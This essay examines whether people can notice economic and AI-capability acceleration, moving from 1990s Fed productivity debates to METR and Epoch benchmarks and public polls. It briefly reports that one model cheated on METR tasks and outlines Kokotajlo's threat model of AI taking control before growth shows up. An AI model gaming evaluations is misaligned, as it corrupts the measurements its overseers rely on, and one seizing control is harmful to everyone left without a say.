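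In 1996 Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the official productivity figures. They found that the figures showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling for two decades, which few people found believable. Many on the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates that year because unemployment was falling, but Greenspan persuaded them to wait. The Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of outside economists who comment on the Fed's decisions, saw no clear evidence in September 1996 of a lasting change in the economy's growth rate.

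The group's view fit the data then available. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first reports showed yearly productivity growth falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. The revised data show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, so Greenspan was right about the direction.

His evidence was weaker than this outcome suggests. Corrado and Slifman showed that the figures were too low, but an error of the same size every year would hide growth without hiding an acceleration. Later corrections also raised growth in the years before the boom. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) puts average growth for 1989 to 1995 at 0.89 percent in the 1996 data and 1.51 percent in the 2026 data. Low inflation had other possible causes, including cheap imports.

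Greenspan was also early. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the improvement was "basically real". In the data that Edge and colleagues used a decade later, productivity grew by 0.5 percent in 1993. If his record had ended in 1994, historians might remember him as another person who mistook an ordinary recovery for a revolution.

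Similar impressions had misled Fed officials in the 1980s. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) describes a July 1984 meeting at which the president of the Boston Fed reported that companies expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment. Paul Volcker, then the chair, had already called the staff's estimate of the trend pessimistic. The staff kept it at about 1.25 percent, and productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year over the decade. When Greenspan, Volcker's successor, asked in 1992 whether the trend might be higher than they thought, the staff reminded him of this episode.

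Informed impressions were wrong in the mid-1980s and right in the mid-1990s, and people at the time had no sure way to tell the difference. Mary Daly, who worked at the San Francisco Fed during the 1990s boom and now runs it, suggests a sign to look for. In the bank's *The AI Moment?* (2026), she recalls that staff who visited factories found companies using computers to redesign how they worked, not just to do the old tasks faster. Factories had done something similar with electricity. Such redesign is a more specific sign than enthusiasm or heavy spending on equipment.

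Kevin Warsh, the current chair, is making a similar bet on AI. Newsmax's *Warsh Bets on AI Boom to Justify Fed Rate Cuts* (2026) quotes him saying "the anecdotes will be there before the data". But Daly cites a survey published in February 2026 of more than 5,000 executives, who reported that AI had had little effect on productivity over the previous three years. Even the business evidence was mixed then, although many companies expected large gains later.

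### Nordhaus's tests

Researchers can look for other changes that should accompany an acceleration, rather than wait for growth to rise. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) does this for the most ambitious version of the claim. It defines the singularity as a boundary after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply.

His theory depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as human labour. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and grows by 20 percent a year, it adds 1 percentage point to total growth. When computing gets cheaper and replaces other inputs easily, people spend a larger share of their money on it, and its contribution rises. When it replaces them poorly, as with a barber's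 labour in a haircut, its share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and slow-growing industries hold down total growth.

If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, the prices of capital goods such as machines and computers should be falling ever faster, and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising towards 100 percent as machines replace workers. According to Futurism, Nordhaus found that only two of his seven indicators behaved as the theory requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the 2021 version of his paper, takes this to mean that it will not arrive before 2100.

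Nordhaus's test of productivity growth would favor a singularity somewhat more today, because growth has picked up since he ran it. But a singularity requires the growth rate to keep rising, and one modest rise falls far short of that.

Several indicators together are more reliable than one, which is also why Kahn and Rich added pay and spending to their model. Another advantage of income shares is that they tend to move more smoothly than growth rates. The date of 2100 is less reliable than the finding that most indicators were not moving, because it comes from extending present trends, and a theory of accelerating growth predicts that those trends will not continue at their present pace. Someone who believes Kurzweil would call this extrapolation another case of the intuitive linear view.

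### Doubling in years, months or weeks

If growth were fast enough, nobody would need these tests. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. In Hanson's speculative next growth mode, output would double every one to three weeks.

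| Output doubles every | Growth in a month | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 1.5% | 19% |
| 1 year | 6% | 100% |
| 3 months | 26% | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 100% | 4,096-fold |
| 2 weeks | more than fourfold | 67 million-fold |

If the economy doubled every four years, it would be twice as large when a student graduated as when she enrolled. It would grow about 19 percent a year, 17 points above the usual 2 percent, a gap more than eight times the yearly noise in the worked example. She could see the change without statistics, because the economy would be adding factories, vehicles and power stations faster than any town she knew had ever grown, but she might still be unsure whether the growth would last.

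If output doubled every year and its mix stayed the same, the country would install as much generating capacity in twelve months as in its entire previous history. Prices, wages and building plans would be out of date within weeks. People would probably argue about who was getting the new wealth rather than whether anything was changing.

If the economy doubled every month, official statistics would be almost useless. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes productivity figures about five weeks after each quarter ends. By then, the economy would be about five times its average size during that quarter. Such growth could last only briefly, as the table's final column shows, because the economy would soon run out of materials or energy.

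It is less certain what ordinary residents would see. People have limited time to consume things, so most of the extra output would presumably be machines, power plants and factories that make more machines. People living near these sites would see them spread week by week. Those farther away might first notice higher electricity bills, higher land prices or the loss of a job, and might not connect these changes with faster growth.

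### Could the decisive change come first?

Waiting for output to accelerate may be the wrong approach. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that AI systems could take control from humans before output accelerates. He cares most about the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and economic growth is a poor warning of that point if it comes afterwards.

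The atomic bomb changed the balance of power in 1945, but nobody could have discovered it from that year's productivity figures. An AI system that a company keeps for its own research could be similarly hard to detect in output statistics. The statistics would include spending on its chips and electricity, but its most important product would be a better AI system that nobody had yet bought.

Nordhaus's arithmetic shows how this could happen even with systems on public sale. Suppose AI services make up 1 percent of the economy and double in a year. They add about 1 percentage point to growth. In the worked example, an increase of that size would take 16 years to confirm if it went no further. If AI services kept doubling every year and each year's output kept its value, they would match the size of the whole original economy within seven years. For the first two or three of those years, someone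 watching total output could easily mistake the change for an ordinary upturn, even though it would be clear at once from the output of AI services alone.

Christiano's definition reflects the opposite expectation, that before anyone builds AI that can transform the world, they will probably build somewhat weaker AI that is still extremely useful. Businesses will pay for this weaker AI, so output should accelerate for some years before the transformation. In reply to a reader, Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth should accelerate there first, but thought most of the argument still applied.

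The disagreement is over two delays: how long AI takes to go from useful to decisive, and how long businesses take to put useful AI to work. Output will rise early enough to warn people if the first delay is ten years and the second is two, but not if the first is two and the second is ten. Past technologies suggest that the second delay can be very long. In a current example from Daly, some banks use AI to review the documents in a loan application, which saves time and money, but they haven't changed the rest of the process. She compares this to a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and leaves the machines where they were.

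## Are people noticing the acceleration of AI?

AI is a good test of whether people notice an acceleration, because measured progress can be compared with public perception. Since 2023, researchers have measured every few months what new AI models can do, without waiting for effects on economic output. Over the same period, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about the pace of AI development.

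### How far AI has come

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test made of real freelance projects. They gave the projects to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

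Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong contributor called djbinder listed the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of them were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

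The first two results show fast growth but cannot show acceleration, since each compares only two dates. A score near zero can also hide years of steady improvement, because a freelance project that is almost good enough counts the same as a hopeless one. The mathematics count clearly shows that progress on famous problems has accelerated, from less than one problem a year to 32 in half a year. But AI that improved steadily could have caused this by reaching the level of difficulty where many of these problems lie.

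### Has the trend itself steepened?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the best-known record of the trend. It estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's time horizon. This horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

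An acceleration would shorten the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, using an older and a newer set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster since 2024 on both sets, but the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The doubling time is 109 days on one set, which means tenfold growth a year, and 89 days on the other, which means 17-fold. *Time Horizon 1.1* also relies on experts' guesses of how long most of the long tasks take people, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

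The test can no longer measure the newest models well. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and its range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to more than 60. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, says that this model's score did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, which may be a statistical artefact. Later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

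Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more formally. Epoch, a research group, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. On Epoch's main index, which combines many tests, scores rose 6 points a year among older models and 14 points a year among reasoning models.

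That describes a single step up to a faster steady pace, although some curves that keep steepening fitted nearly as well. The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, which used unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

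Progress may have sped up again after October 2025. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

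The public had little chance of noticing this second step. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Epoch AI's scores for released models are consistent with this. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year in both periods.

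### Do the scales mean anything?

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis raises a basic objection to all such estimates. To say that progress is speeding up, you need a scale on which every extra point is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. Test scores can rank models but not measure the distance between them. Anyone could stretch the upper end of Epoch's index so that a straight line curved upwards, without changing any model's rank.

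Revenue avoids part of this problem, since a dollar is the same unit each year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no company grows faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger part of the total.

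Ramez Naam doubts that the test scores reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-defined tasks, so both findings could be right.

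There is good evidence that AI began improving faster on checkable tasks around late 2024, and weaker evidence that progress sped up again a year later. It is still unclear how far either change extends to messier work.

### What the polls measure

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May and 65 percent three weeks later.

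Polls from 2023 and 2025 give no sign that demand for slower AI development grew as AI became far more capable. In 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in 2025, 77 percent of Americans thought companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The wording of the polls differs too much for an exact comparison.

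The answer "too fast" also mixes speed with approval, as do questions about whether science changes life too fast. A 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that AI "progresses fast on its own" and that the speed didn't bother her. She had noticed the speed but would not be counted among those who call it too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans called it too fast, although both groups use the same AI.

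Pew has used the same wording each time to ask whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In June 2025, 10 percent were more excited and 50 percent were more concerned. In June 2026, the figures were 9 and 52 percent (Pew Research Center, 2026). The answers hardly changed, although models improved greatly during that year.

Other questions do show growing worry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in a December 2025 poll, up 7 points from two years earlier. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Some people may have become more worried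 because they saw AI improving faster, but they could also have been reacting to its spread or to fears about jobs.

In the most useful question from the same Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent of people said AI was advancing faster than they had expected, according to The Decoder. This does not show that they noticed an acceleration, because anyone who expects straight-line progress will find steady exponential growth surprisingly fast. Some of the other 49 percent may have expected rapid progress after years of bold predictions.

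Many poll respondents had little experience with AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that 38 percent of Americans never used it in everyday life in November 2025, down from 51 percent in April. The share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent over the same period. In the Fox News poll, 52 percent of voters used AI rarely or never.

People also tend to rate AI's present abilities modestly. At the end of May 2026, YouGov found that 43 percent of Americans thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21 percent thought it was about the same, and only 17 percent thought it was better. The poll came near the start of the six months in which 32 famous mathematical problems were solved. The answers are not necessarily mistaken, since YouGov did not specify which humans or what kind of reasoning, and AI was far better at some kinds than at others.

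### The disappointment over GPT-5

Many people complained when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some users missed the warmer manner of an earlier model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying customers. The software that chose between quick and careful versions of GPT-5 also broke down for part of the first day, which made many answers worse.

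By METR's current estimates, GPT-5 was about as good as the trend implied. Its time horizon was 214 minutes, compared with 121 for o3, released less than four months earlier. That is a 77 percent increase, compared with the 82 percent expected from a doubling time of 131 days. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and o3 scored 147.1, a slightly smaller gain than the trend implied. METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at only 138 minutes, so people who followed the figures at the time had a worse impression of the model.

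AI improved a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but in small steps. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on Epoch's index, almost 24 points below GPT-5. Nine other models held the record in between, so the average step was 2.4 points. GPT-5 beat the previous record by 2.5. Anyone who had tried each new model and hoped GPT-5 would show two years of progress at once would have been disappointed.

People who had not tried reasoning models should have noticed a bigger jump with GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that before GPT-5 launched, 7 percent of subscribers to the standard paid plan and fewer than 1 percent of free users used reasoning models on a given day. Most of the others had been using GPT-4o, which scored about 21 points below GPT-5 on the index. But a few days after the launch, only 7 percent of free users were using the reasoning version, so most of the public had not seen GPT-5 at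 its best when experts were arguing about its scores.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial can show whether a particular person's impression is right, which polls and reviews can't. METR ran one in early 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

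The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. Outside experts were wrong too, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

In the recordings, programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Waiting and checking may feel easier than writing code, which could make a longer task seem shorter. The programmers also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from the AI.

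The trial is strong evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a technology speeds up their own work. The effect of a tool at one moment should be easier to judge than a change in the pace of progress over several years. But the trial was small, and its range of uncertainty runs from 2 to 39 percent slower. It does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, especially beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

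METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) covers a second trial, which began in August 2025. Programmers returning from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4 percent faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers refused to join or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing.

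The tools had improved a great deal in the meantime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6's was twelve times as long. The programmers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they noticed the improvement, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have contributed. Programmers in the first trial were also confident that AI was helping when it wasn't, so a strong preference for a tool is weak evidence of how much time it saves.

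Anthropic's employees give even higher estimates. In informal polls, those using its best internal model in October 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a weaker model, they had said about half that. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic report for using a staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how badly people estimate such gains.

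But a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Research also requires experiments on computers that staff have to share. According to Todd, Anthropic estimated that making its staff four times as productive would less than double its rate of progress.

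### How soon did specialists notice?

Researchers recognised the first AI acceleration fairly quickly. METR's original report noted in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that this estimate relied on only six data points. Epoch published stronger evidence in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. Economists took about five years to recognise the full extent of the 1970s productivity slowdown. The AI acceleration was much easier to detect because the rate of improvement more than doubled and new models appeared every few weeks.

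The pace of AI progress surprised people who study it full-time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as the lower end of the likely range. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

Specialists' impressions can also change more suddenly than the trend in AI capabilities. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI's output as slop in October 2025. By December, Karpathy was comparing the effect of new coding agents on the profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 5 points in those two months, a larger rise than usual but not a dramatic one. Agents had probably become just reliable enough for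 programmers to trust them with whole tasks.

### Why easy questions hide progress

Most people use AI for fairly easy things. The voters in the Fox News poll who used it at least monthly mostly did research, asked questions or got help with writing. Models could already do most of this well by 2024, so people using later models for the same things would see little improvement. The curve that METR fits to its results shows how large this effect can be. In the table, the chance of success falls with task length as it typically does for the recent models METR has tested.

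| Time horizon | Success on a 5-minute task | Success on an 8-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 88% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 98.5% | 64% |
| 64 hours | 99.5% | 84% |

When the horizon grows from 4 hours to 64, someone who gives the model only five-minute tasks sees its success rate rise from 96 to 99.5 percent, while someone who gives it day-long tasks sees it go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. These figures are for software tasks, but people in other fields should also see little change if they ask only for things that AI already does well. A school pupil and a research mathematician who use the same model every day could therefore disagree about whether it has improved.

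Persistent weak spots can also hide progress. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests hide a model's worst performance because they measure its best. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a person who watches a model misread a simple picture may reasonably wonder how it can be good at mathematics.

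Specialists, by contrast, see improvements that others can't. They give models harder tasks, can tell whether the answers are right, and sometimes use models that aren't public. According to Todd, most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau while people in Silicon Valley debated whether its growth was exponential or faster. But specialists also most want the work to succeed, and the programmers in METR's first trial show how badly experts can misjudge what they observe firsthand.

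### When wonders become routine

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) predicted that people would get used to the acceleration of AI. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, but that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described the singularity as a process in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". For example, people amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He said that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but that the curve is smooth.

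This is a fair account of how people adapt, and it would explain why opinion about the pace barely changed while AI improved so much. But people would also be unimpressed if AI had stalled, so their lack of amazement isn't evidence for Altman's view. His forecasts for specific years are more useful. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics bear this out. He expected robots that could do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027.

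Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* argues that the world as a whole is not speeding up. Its author's father, born in 1942, had seen people walk on the Moon by the age of 27, while large infrastructure projects today often take decades. The essay attributes AI's very rapid progress to capability, money and attention coming together rather than to any general law. People who follow AI news closely may therefore assume that everything else is moving just as fast.

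In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes like this depend more on people's views of technological history than on the technology itself. They note that Henry Adams, extending his law of acceleration, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, the year Altman's essay appeared.

Altman expects AI to speed up its own development, and eventually science and industry too, whereas *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* argues that rapid progress lasts only while people keep giving it money and attention. METR's report on Anthropic supports the first part of Altman's prediction. It found that AI itself, rather than faster growth in the computing power used for training, probably caused most of the recent speed-up. For the rest of the economy, the evidence so far is a modest rise in productivity growth that may have little to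 do with AI.
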